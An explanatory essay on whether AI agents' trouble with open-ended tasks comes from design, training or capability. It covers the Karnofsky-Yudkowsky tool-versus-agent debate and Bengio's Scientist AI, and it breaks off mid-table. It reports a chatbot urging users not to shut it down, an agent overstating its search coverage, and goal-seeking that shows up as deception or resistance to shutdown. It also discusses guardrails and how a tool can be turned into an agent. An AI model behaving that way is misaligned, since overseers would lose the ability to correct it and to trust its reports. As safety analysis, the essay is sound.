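# AI tools and open-ended tasks: whether the limit lies in design or in capability

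## What "tool", "agent" and "open-ended task" mean

Most current AI products rely on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text. The products differ in how much they may do by themselves. An AI tool gives information or proposes actions, and a person decides and acts. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each one to choose the next. Both often do poorly on open-ended tasks, which have a vague goal, many steps and no clear test of success. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame the set-up and argue that the systems could do the work if people let them act or gave them better software to act through. Others blame the way developers trained the models, or argue that the models lack the ability altogether.

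### One request in four set-ups

A manager at a retail chain might type "find out why our sales fell and fix it" into any of several very different products built on the same model.

In a plain chat window, the model has only the information the manager pastes in, so the manager has already decided which figures matter. The reply will probably be a list of plausible causes. The manager picks one, checks it and makes any fixes. With web search, the model can also draw on outside information such as the weather, a competitor's promotion or the dates of public holidays, but the manager still supplies the internal figures, chooses among the causes and acts.

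Suppose the model can use the sales database and the pricing system but must ask for approval at each step. It proposes a query, the manager approves it, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. The manager no longer has to think up the steps but must still judge them, which is hard for somebody who can't tell a good query from a poor one. If the same agent is instead left alone for a day, the manager supplies only one sentence in the morning. The system then decides what counts as a fall, which cause to accept, whether "fix it" covers a 15% discount, and when the job is finished, or it proceeds without settling these questions.

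Judgement means deciding what matters, what to do next, when to stop and when to ask, where no rule settles it. People exercise much of it without noticing. *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent* (2026) describes this for online retail, where explaining a drop can take an analyst hours or days. The weather and a rival's promotion may both be real causes, but the analyst has to find the few causes that contributed most. Background knowledge matters just as much. *DataSage* (2025) reports a case in which a data-analysis agent attributed a sharp drop in sales in northern China in early February to random variance. A local manager would presumably have thought of the Lunar New Year. The same agent flagged a marketing campaign for its low conversion rate, although the company had aimed the campaign at long-term brand building.

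### The model and what surrounds it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes two broad stages of training. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular job. Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a training program adjusts it towards whatever earns reward. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Automatic checks work only for tasks where somebody can write the check.

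A trained model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The software around the model is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many papers. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory. For an agent, it also runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model produces the next action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system as an AI agent only if it has this loop.

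The harness can also hold approval checkpoints, which enforce the system's permissions, meaning what it may do without anybody's approval. Developers set these checkpoints quite differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products and found that command-line agents typically ask before they edit a file or run a command, while browser agents tend to ask only at risky moments such as logins and payments. The manager's four products differ only in harness and permissions.

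### Autonomy, agency and capability

These terms have no settled definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects rival definitions of "agent" from companies and researchers. OpenAI's stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's stresses a model's control over its own process and its use of tools. The paper also describes several competing scales of autonomy. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues puts "AI as a tool" at the bottom and reserves "agent" for full autonomy at the top, which would exclude nearly everything now sold as an agent. The lowest level of the OECD's scale fits a tool better, because the system recommends an action and only the human decides whether to take it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used "tool" in a similar sense when he contrasted tools with agents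 in 2012.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy, agency and capability, which are the most useful distinctions for the sales example. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and in practice it depends heavily on which tools the agent has. Capability is how well the agent performs, usually on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). An agent with only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all day and so has a lot of autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user.

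Adding web search to the manager's chat window gives it more agency without changing its autonomy. Autonomy increases when a system can work alone for a day instead of needing approval at every step, though this adds no agency. Neither change affects the model's capability.

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels and name each one after the role left to the user.

| User's role | What Feng and colleagues describe | The sales request at that level |
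|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand and acts only when the user invokes it or approves | The manager opens the sales data and the agent suggests a chart |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | The manager talks to shop staff while the agent compares regions |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The agent asks whether profit margin matters more than volume |
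| 4. Approver | The agent stops only at blockers, for missing credentials or before consequential actions | The agent prepares a discount and waits for sign-off |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read the logs or switch it off | The discount goes live and the manager reads about it |

The names can mislead, because an agent that needs approval for each step belongs near the bottom of this scale. Feng and colleagues treat having to consult the user before every action as low autonomy. At level 4, the user approves only what the agent brings to them. The agent left alone for a day is at level 4 if it stops for approval before changing a price, and at level 5 if the manager can intervene only by switching it off.

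They argue that autonomy is a design decision by describing a workable agent at each of the five levels while keeping the model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same. The developer changes only three things between versions: when the agent pauses, what it asks and whether the user can edit its plan. If one model supports all five levels, its capability can't have determined the level. Companies already behave roughly this way. Staufer and colleagues found single products that run from level 1 in ordinary chat to somewhere between levels 3 and 5 in a "deep research" mode. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework written for a large enterprise, uses an assessment of what an agent can do to inform, but not determine, how much autonomy it gets. Some researchers also claim that there is a deployment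 overhang, meaning that models exercise less autonomy in use than they can handle.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the five levels but argue that autonomy and agency are coupled once the work has to be reliable. More autonomy gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes, so what the agent is allowed to do has to be limited to what the model can handle unaided. They consider it viable for an agent to monitor new legislation all day with read-only access, or to update official records when a human triggers each step. They think an agent with both high autonomy and high agency is still the hardest to deploy.

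Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy that doesn't fit the original definition, which was how much autonomy a developer gives an agent. They would first run the agent on test tasks with no help, then add user involvement round by round until it passes a set threshold, and assign the level from the involvement it needed. A better model would pass with less help and so receive a higher level, even if nobody changed the design. The procedure therefore measures how much autonomy an agent can sustain.

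### Open-ended tasks, and long ones that are merely long

An open-ended task has a partly unspecified goal, no prescribed steps, and success that is hard to check. It usually also takes a long time. The sales request has all of these features. "Fix it" might mean recovering revenue this quarter or stopping the decline within two years, and if sales rise next month, the agent's discount may not be the cause.

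*LHAW* (2026), a method for making test tasks vague on purpose, gives a short example of a missing goal: an instruction to launch a campaign that doesn't define success. *Forage V2* (2026) focuses on the missing end point. It defines an open-world task as one where nobody tells the agent what a complete result would be, so the agent has to find out as part of the work. It describes an earlier experiment in which an agent collecting documents from an archive and a set of historical publications reported 100% coverage when it had found 15.9% of what was there. The agent had no independent count of the total, and it treated what it had found as everything that existed.

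A task can be long without having this problem. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The work took weeks of agent time and cost about $20,000, but an agent can check at any time whether the compiler compiles the Linux kernel. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style computer workflows, likewise gives the agent only a high-level goal but requires a final state that evaluators can score. The best-known measure of progress, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model could have a horizon of many hours on tasks like the compiler and still do badly on the manager's request, which might take an analyst an afternoon.

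Checkable work is also easier to train on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that software engineering suits agents unusually well because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, which makes a good training signal. Kapoor and colleagues say more generally that a task specified exactly enough to serve as a benchmark is specified exactly enough to train on. Strong results on such tasks may therefore reflect how easily developers could apply reinforcement learning to them, which was not easy for most open-ended tasks.

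### Three kinds of limit

Suppose the manager's agent fails by blaming the weather and cutting every price by 15%. The failure could have three quite different causes.

The failure reflects a design limit if better permissions or a better harness would remove it without changing the trained model. For example, the agent may have had no access to the promotions calendar. The failure reflects a trained-in limit if no set-up would remove it from the finished model, but different post-training would. For example, developers may have rewarded the model for answering at once, so it never asked what the manager meant by "fix". The failure reflects a capability limit if it remains even with the best harness and the best post-training now available.

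The basic test is to vary the set-up while holding the model fixed, then vary the model while holding the set-up fixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gathers figures that show why varying the set-up matters. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness called SWE-agent and 34% in a more general one. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 46% and 12%. Anyone who had tested Sonnet 4.5 only in the general harness would have wrongly concluded that a third of the tasks were beyond it.

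*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, turns the test into arithmetic. It writes each score as a sum:

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is model $m$'s difference from that average, and $\beta_h$ is the same for harness $h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ measures how much better a harness suits one model than another, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the variation between repeated runs, numbered by $\sigma$. For example, the four leaderboard scores average 40. Sonnet 4.5 is 11 points above that average and GPT-5 is 11 below, while SWE-agent is 17 above and the general harness is 17 below. These effects add up to the four scores exactly, so the interaction here is zero. Squaring them gives 289 for the harness and 121 for the model, so the harness accounts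 for about 70% of the variation. Two models and two harnesses are far too few to generalise from, and a third model on the same leaderboard, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points when the harness changed, so a fuller table would show some interaction.

The second half of the test shows that the model also matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 inside one harness raised the score on a set of real software problems from 49.0% to 73.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet held fixed, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses. For the later Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. The evidence is mixed on whether better models need less help from their harness, since the leaderboard figures for Sonnet 4.5, a model of about the same generation, suggest that they don't.

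How much the harness matters seems to depend a lot on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The value was 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on a set of web-browsing tasks, though the uncertainty around the lower figure is wide (0.004 to 0.577). The paper recommends trying several harnesses before attributing success or failure to the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) takes a similar approach, testing each of five models with each of three harnesses, with predictions registered before any data were collected.

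The test requires a score, so it works well on software problems and web tasks but much less well on a task like "find out why our sales fell and fix it". Kapoor and colleagues note that open-ended tasks usually have no simple pass or fail, that judging them takes an expert a long time, and that the typical experiment is a single run. We can't tell from one run in one harness whether the result is due to the model, the harness or luck.

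### Why training spoils the simple choice

Training doesn't fit well into the usual split between design and capability, as the habit of asking for clarification shows. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn conversation, describes most general-purpose language models as largely reactive because developers trained them mainly on single questions with single answers. These models tend to answer at once even when the request leaves out something essential. Changing permissions doesn't fix this, because an agent that is free to ask the manager a question may still not ask one.

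Yet the deficit doesn't look like a lack of ability either. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, for questions that went beyond what the user had already provided. The trained model beat OpenAI's o3-mini by 18% on automatic metrics. Those metrics are an imperfect guide to whether a question helps anybody, but a model that small probably doesn't have some deep capacity that o3-mini lacks. More likely, nobody had rewarded o3-mini for asking. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to a clean comparison because it tests the same models before and after supervised fine-tuning. The base models failed completely on ambiguous queries but reached high accuracy after fine-tuning. Even then, the paper found that models still answered wrongly after taking the right step, so what looks like one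 failure can involve both a limit that comes from training and a separate problem.

Varying the model therefore requires two separate experiments. Swapping in a different model shows that the shortfall belongs to the first model, but not whether the cause is its training or its underlying ability. Retraining the same base model can distinguish the two, but usually only the developer can do that. The manager can change the settings but not the training, so to the manager a limit caused by training looks the same as a missing ability. Any finding of a capability limit is also provisional, because it depends on the best harness and post-training tried so far.

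## The view that an AI can be highly capable while humans do the acting

Holden Karnofsky contrasted tools with agents because he thought that working out the best thing to do is separate from doing it. A computer could therefore become far better than any person at working out what to do while people still did the acting. If he was right, the model behind the retail manager's plain chat window could be as capable as any agent. Its poor results on an open-ended request would come mostly from what the manager didn't show it or didn't carry out, so the limit would lie in design.

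### Google Maps and the two-step scheme

Karnofsky developed the idea in 2011 while arguing with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, about the Singularity Institute. This non-profit, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI means AI that at least matches people across nearly all intellectual work. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a paraphrased transcript of one call and the six weeks of emails that followed. In 2012 Karnofsky included the argument in a long public critique of the institute, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces that part.

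His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore the advice. Google Maps is better than most people at planning routes, but the driver still controls the car.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both begin by calculating which action would do best on a chosen measure, given the data they already have. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, giving the recommended action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. The agent carries out the action. Programmers can build either a tool or an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky claimed is possible with nearly all modern software. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show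 *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television but could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each.

*Tools versus agents*, a post that restates the scheme, illustrates the gain in safety with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases. If it is a tool, a person reads both plans before either is carried out. Karnofsky added that a tool has no reason to mislead its user, because it isn't trying to bring about any outcome.

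He was more tentative about capability, but it seemed to him that intelligence inherently consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, a system loses no intelligence when its programmers leave out the instructions to act. He also said that a tool should be the "default picture" of how AGI will work, since practically all software so far could run that way.

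### The program Karnofsky wrote for Tallinn

Tallinn doubted that anyone could mark off a class of powerful systems that only report. Karnofsky replied on 18 May 2011 with a sketch of a program for what he called the "Google Maps AGI". It works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a scoring rule that gives every outcome a number.
2. A loop goes through a fixed list of all possible actions. For each one, `prediction_function` predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data, and the scoring rule gives that outcome its number.
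3. The program remembers whichever action has scored highest so far.
4. `report` displays the winner, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Suppose the manager's list contains three actions and the scoring rule is next quarter's revenue. The program predicts £1.9 million if the company does nothing, £2.1 million with a 15% discount and £2.4 million if it brings back a cancelled promotion, so it reports the promotion. If a programmer changes only the last line, replacing `report` with `execute`, the program restarts the promotion itself.

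Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` needed to do anything that people and computers could not do in 2011. Tallinn replied that this was the function that worried him, and later called it a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. He asked how anyone could be sure that a system working on a very hard question wouldn't do something like take over more computers to answer it. Karnofsky answered that people can predict the consequences of an action without performing it, so a program should be able to as well.

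Tallinn also pointed out that the arrangement would be easy to undo, because a trivial "master" program could repeatedly query the predictor for the best next action and carry it out. Karnofsky conceded that this would probably produce a powerful agent. That is a serious objection to the idea that tools are safe, but it supports Karnofsky's side on capability. If a few lines of code can turn a tool into a formidable agent, the tool already had nearly all of the ability.

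The fixed set of data is a bigger problem for open-ended work. The manager's files can't show how customers will respond to a promotion that nobody has tried. Karnofsky wrote in the 2012 essay that if more data would help, the tool can state what it would collect and why, and a person can decide. Once some kinds of request have proved reliable, people can let the system skip approval for them, so the tool can gain autonomy one domain at a time.

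### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered at length. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, starts with the loop through all possible actions, because no real planner has one. Even a route planner examines only a small part of the map. He says that he would build one with A* search (pronounced "A star"), a textbook method that gives each partly built route $n$ a score:

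$$f(n) = g(n) + w\,h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the cost of the route so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. The program always extends the route with the lowest score. With $w = 1$ and an estimate that is never too high, it finds the lowest-cost route. A larger $w$ makes the program rely more on the estimate, so it usually finishes sooner, but the route's cost may be up to $w$ times the minimum. With $w = 1.5$, a driver whose best route takes 100 minutes might get one that takes 150.

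Short solutions to a Rubik's Cube are very hard to find, even though a program can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns will do. Straight-line distance is a good guide on a road map, but the cube has no equivalent, since nobody can look at two positions and see how many turns separate them. Yudkowsky says it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by working out the deep structure of the puzzle and writing new software to exploit it. He concludes that an AI able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

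This is a point about capability, and I think it's the best one in the reply.

Karnofsky thought nearly all the difficulty lay in prediction, but predicting the result of a move on a Rubik's Cube is trivial, while learning to plan the moves took mathematicians decades. This doesn't mean that a strong planner must act on the outside world, since the mathematicians needed only their heads and their computers. But a system that writes a program, runs it, looks at the result and decides what to try next is already working in a loop as an agent does, even if it only ever gives people a report. The line between calculating and acting then depends on what the system is allowed to interact with while it calculates.

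Reporting is also harder than Karnofsky's one-word function suggests. A full explanation of why Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, chose a pawn move would be a tree of billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check by eye that the protein will fold as predicted. The designer might require plans that the user understands, but the program would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user, and a slightly wrong scoring rule could favour explanations that persuade over ones that inform.

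In the comments below his reply, Yudkowsky gives a more everyday example. Two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. The report needs to mention the music, but it can't list every consequence because the list would never end. Whoever writes it has to know what she cares about, so the tool needs judgement even though it never acts. In the manager's case, it would have to decide whether a report on the discount should mention the regular customers who paid full price yesterday. Poor reporting makes the tool less capable, because it wastes a good calculation, and less safe, because a person can only veto what the report shows.

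Yudkowsky's remaining point is that most of the software people choose to build acts without asking, though Karnofsky had noticed the kind that makes suggestions. Computers reallocate their own memory, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. This suggests that buyers may not want tools, but it doesn't show that tools would be less intelligent or less safe.

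Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run in full. He proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would have no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then implement it by other means. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's internal models could take any form and that its plans are bare output signals, so there might be nothing readable to print. Karnofsky replied that nobody can read Google Maps' raw calculations either, yet its interface works. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Its 107 blended algorithms made its recommendations very hard to explain. The exchange ended without either of them showing whether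 people could keep building good interfaces as systems became more capable.

### Drexler's services

Both men pictured a single very capable system. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned that picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposed "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a proof, and then stops. The collection as a whole has general ability because it includes services that develop new ones when a customer needs something no existing service can do.

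Drexler distinguished learning from doing, which people often conflate. A translation system may need broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but it doesn't need plans for acting on it. AI could also improve without any single system that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many tasks, and automating them one by one could speed progress enormously. People would choose what to build and what to use it for. Agents could be one product among many, but nobody would have to build an all-purpose agent to get all-purpose ability.

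Drexler's proposal answers Yudkowsky's cube rather well, since a research service can invent algorithms within a budget and hand over the result. Open-ended tasks are harder for it. The manager's request doesn't arrive divided into bounded jobs, so somebody has to decide that the problem calls for a comparison of regions, then a look at competitors' prices, and then nothing further. If the manager divides it up, the outcome can be poor even when the services are excellent. If a coordinating service does, that service has the open-ended task, and the task is just as hard. Developers have also partly departed from Drexler's proposal. They now sell one general model for translation, coding and advice, though they often run it in separate, limited sessions much like his services.

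### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has put forward the most detailed recent version of the view. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a person with locked-in syndrome can be highly intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes in the world to others.

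Goal-directedness is the least obvious of these, but their examples clarify it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities isn't, but it acquires a preference if developers give errors on one category double weight. A language model fresh from pre-training only predicts text. Post-training usually gives it goals, and a harness that repeatedly prompts it with a goal can do the same.

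Scientist AI is a proposed system that would be intelligent but have no goals and be able to do almost nothing except state probabilities. Its proponents argue that removing any one of three properties (intelligence, goals or the ability to act) would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. The design restricts the last two in case one safeguard fails.

The design pairs a world model, which generates theories that would explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Go illustrates the reason for separating them. Its rules fit on about a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Similarly, a description of how the world works may be much smaller than the network needed to answer questions about it, and the inference machine can learn to answer them from examples that the world model generates.

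The world model doesn't settle on one theory. It weights each theory $T$ by how well it predicts the data $D$ and by how short it is:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. To find the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$, the inference machine averages over all the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

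Suppose two theories explain a fall in sales equally well. The first is that a rival cut its prices. The second adds a fault on the company's website and is three bits longer, so it gets an eighth of the first theory's weight. The manager asks whether a discount would raise revenue. The chance is 70% under the first theory and 25% under the second, so the answer is their weighted average, 65%. An ordinary neural network may use only one of the theories, because standard training doesn't penalise it for ignoring an equally good explanation. Real systems couldn't list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the weighted average.

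Bengio and colleagues also want the system to distinguish what is true from what somebody wrote. A shop manager's memo blaming the weather is evidence that the manager made that claim, perhaps because the weather was the cause or because the manager wanted to avoid blame. A language model trained only to continue text does not have this distinction built in.

They argue that a system like this could help to design experiments without being an agent, because its probabilities already contain what the choice requires. The standard method in Bayesian statistics is to pick the experiment $e$ that should reduce uncertainty most:

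$$\text{gain}(e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(T \mid y, e)\right]$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty expected to remain once the result $y$ is known. Suppose the two theories are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. The manager could check whether sales also fell in the physical shops. If the chance of that is 90% under the price theory and 10% under the website theory, the check would reduce the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits on average. A customer survey whose result has a 60% chance under one theory and a 50% chance under the other would reduce it by less than 0.01 bits. The system can rank the shop check first without wanting anything, and a person can carry it out.

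No one yet knows whether this can be built at scale. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the inference methods only on theories that are in particular domains and short enough for a fairly small network to generate. They also acknowledge that the system could miss a good theory, and compare the search to finding every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. Giving the system all existing scientific theories would help, but it might still miss the ones nobody has thought of.

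Tallinn's "master" program is also relevant here because a user could keep asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do next, carry out each answer and feed in the results. The proposed defence is a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates the chance of harm and blocks answers when that estimate exceeds a threshold. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards. Computer scientists argued in 2025, on mathematical grounds, that judgement can't be separated from intelligence and left to a filter. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

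Bengio now pursues the plan at LawZero, where he is co-president and scientific director. By July 2026 LawZero had set out a formal safety case for Scientist AI. The case concerns "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. Mild cases look like flattery, and serious ones like deception or resistance to shutdown. LawZero also lists a non-technical overview in which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out. These arguments for the design don't establish how well a working Scientist AI would answer the manager's question, or whether it would match an agent trained with the same resources.

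### Who picks the question?

Most of the examples so far begin with a question that somebody has already chosen. Open-ended work often doesn't.

This view leaves the choice of question to people more firmly than any other part of the work, and for Scientist AI that follows from the definitions. Information gain ranks experiments once somebody has said what they want to know about. The manager might care about this quarter's revenue, the survival of the northern shops or whether a new brand is catching on, and could learn something about each. To rank these questions, a system would need to value one kind of knowledge above another, which begins to look like the preference its designers set out to remove.

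This division of labour can work well. Anthropic (2026) discusses a physics result, publicised by OpenAI in February 2026, to which the model contributed a simple formula behind complicated expressions. The paper would have been interesting without the formula, but the formula let the physicists go further, and they report having already used the same approach on a related problem. Anthropic summarises the pattern as "humans identify the problem, models simplify and generalize", and asks how far it extends to work with less algebraic structure, of which the manager's problem has very little.

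Some researchers have also let AI choose the research question. The AI Scientist is an agentic system that turns an idea into a finished paper, and according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one of its manuscripts passed peer review at a 2025 workshop. So a person doesn't strictly have to pick the topic. But one accepted workshop paper is weak evidence that the system picks good topics, and it provides no comparison with a researcher who chose the topic and used the same model as a tool.

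Noticing an anomaly seems easier to delegate. A good world model assigns a probability to everything it observes, so it can flag very unlikely observations. If the data-analysis agent in the *DataSage* example had had a proper model of the Chinese calendar, it would have predicted the February drop in northern sales and raised no alarm. But Scientist AI only answers queries and keeps no lasting memory between them, so someone has to arrange for it to be given the sales figures each morning and asked whether anything is odd. They also have to decide how unlikely an event must be to flag it, since a large retailer will have a one-in-a-thousand event in some shop every day.

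Deciding when to stop similarly involves both an estimate of how much is done and a judgment about how much is enough. A calibrated system could have estimated that the document-collecting agent in *Forage V2* was probably far from completing its archive search. Whether 80% coverage would be enough depends on what the collection is for and what another day of searching would cost. A person who knows the threshold can set it in advance, but a manager who asks an AI to "find out why our sales fell and fix it" may only learn what counts as enough after seeing the first few answers.

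A tool could meet more of the needs of open-ended work than current chat products do by offering competing explanations, calibrated probabilities, and a ranked list of what to check next. The person would still have to set the aims and judge when to stop. An experienced analyst might do very well with that arrangement, but the retail manager would get better advice than before and still find it about as hard to judge. The number of decisions is also a problem. A task with 400 steps that each need two minutes of attention would take more than 13 hours of a person's time, and at some point people will approve steps without reading them.

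All of this assumes that a system can become equally capable without acting. The writer Gwern Branwen denied that in his reply to Karnofsky.

### How the 2012 forecasts have fared

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben West asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum which side of the dispute had been right, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023). They disagreed. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI was far more general than the tool camp had expected, yet "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he would have expected such generality to require agency. He was tempted to call it a draw, though he noted that Karnofsky's narrower claim, that AI needn't be an agent, seemed to describe the world of 2023. Habryka disputed that AI was so non-agentic, arguing that language models predict people, who are agents,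 and that Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI development was heading towards agents by default. He would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people, provided that nobody had deliberately held them back. RobertM thought the distinction was confused, because a plan good enough to steer the future is dangerous no matter who carries it out. A LessWrong commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

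Kokotajlo's five years aren't up, but after more than three of them, the outcome of his test is no longer in much doubt. Agents already work through projects as long as the C compiler project, and companies sell them widely. As a forecast of what companies would build, the tool-as-default picture fits the chat assistants of 2023 better than the products of 2026.

The idea that the last step can be switched between reporting and executing has held up much better. In a current agent, the harness executes the actions, so a developer can put a person between the model's proposal and its execution by changing a setting. But Karnofsky also expected the tool to lay out its options, with scores and predicted consequences, for people to inspect. A language model doesn't normally work from such a list. It produces a proposal, and if someone asks for reasons, it produces more text, which may not match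 whatever led to the proposal. People can therefore stop an action before it happens, but they lack most of the transparency Karnofsky expected, and Yudkowsky's worry about `report` looks well founded.

His worry about understanding the user has held up less well. He had counted understanding what a user wants among the parts of the program that nobody knew how to build. In 2023, another commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that ChatGPT mostly reads instructions with ordinary common sense, and someone else credited its training on human text. Vague requests still cause trouble, but the typical failure is a sensible guess at the wrong goal rather than an absurdly literal reading.

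Karnofsky's forecasts about how people would behave have proved the least accurate of his forecasts. In his emails to Tallinn, he said that developers wouldn't connect a system to the means of acting until they were very confident it was safe, and that they were unlikely to give an AGI an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world. No one agrees on whether today's systems count as AGI, so the prediction about AGI hasn't strictly failed. But Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents while nobody knows how to set an agent's goals reliably. Tallinn had put the chance at under 10%, and probably under 1%, that the first AGI would be a harmless tool like Google Maps and never be used to build anything else.

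Neither man expected the route developers took. Karnofsky thought people would probably have to understand how humans make predictions and copy the method into better hardware. He found it hard to imagine general intelligence coming from trial and error, which seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. Developers did get a powerful predictor first, but by training it on text, without understanding how it works inside. They then added trial and error through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as coding. The most capable models today have had both kinds of training, so we can't infer from their success how far a system could get by prediction alone.

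## The view that an AI barred from acting will be less capable

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects agents to beat tools in the market, partly because a system that waits for a person is slow. He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system gets better at answering questions by choosing what to compute, what data to learn from and what to try. He counts each of these choices as an action. If he is right, a developer who rules out actions for safety would also get a system that is worse at working things out.

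If he is right, the retail manager's chat assistant may have a deeper problem than missing sales figures, because some of what it needs to know could only come from trying to fix things. That depends on when the ban on acting applies, though. Gwern's tool AI has two separate restrictions. It learns only from data that somebody gives it, and it cannot affect the outside world. A developer could let a model act freely during training and then sell it as an adviser, or train it only on text and then connect it to the company's pricing system. A ban on acting during training could leave a trained-in limit, while a ban on the finished model acting causes a design limit.

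### Actions at every level

Gwern goes through the parts of a neural network and its training and finds choices worth making in nearly all of them. Most of his examples date from 2015 to 2019. The last column below shows whether a tool in Karnofsky's sense could still make the choice.

| What the system chooses | An example from Gwern | Can a tool still do it? |
|---|---|---|
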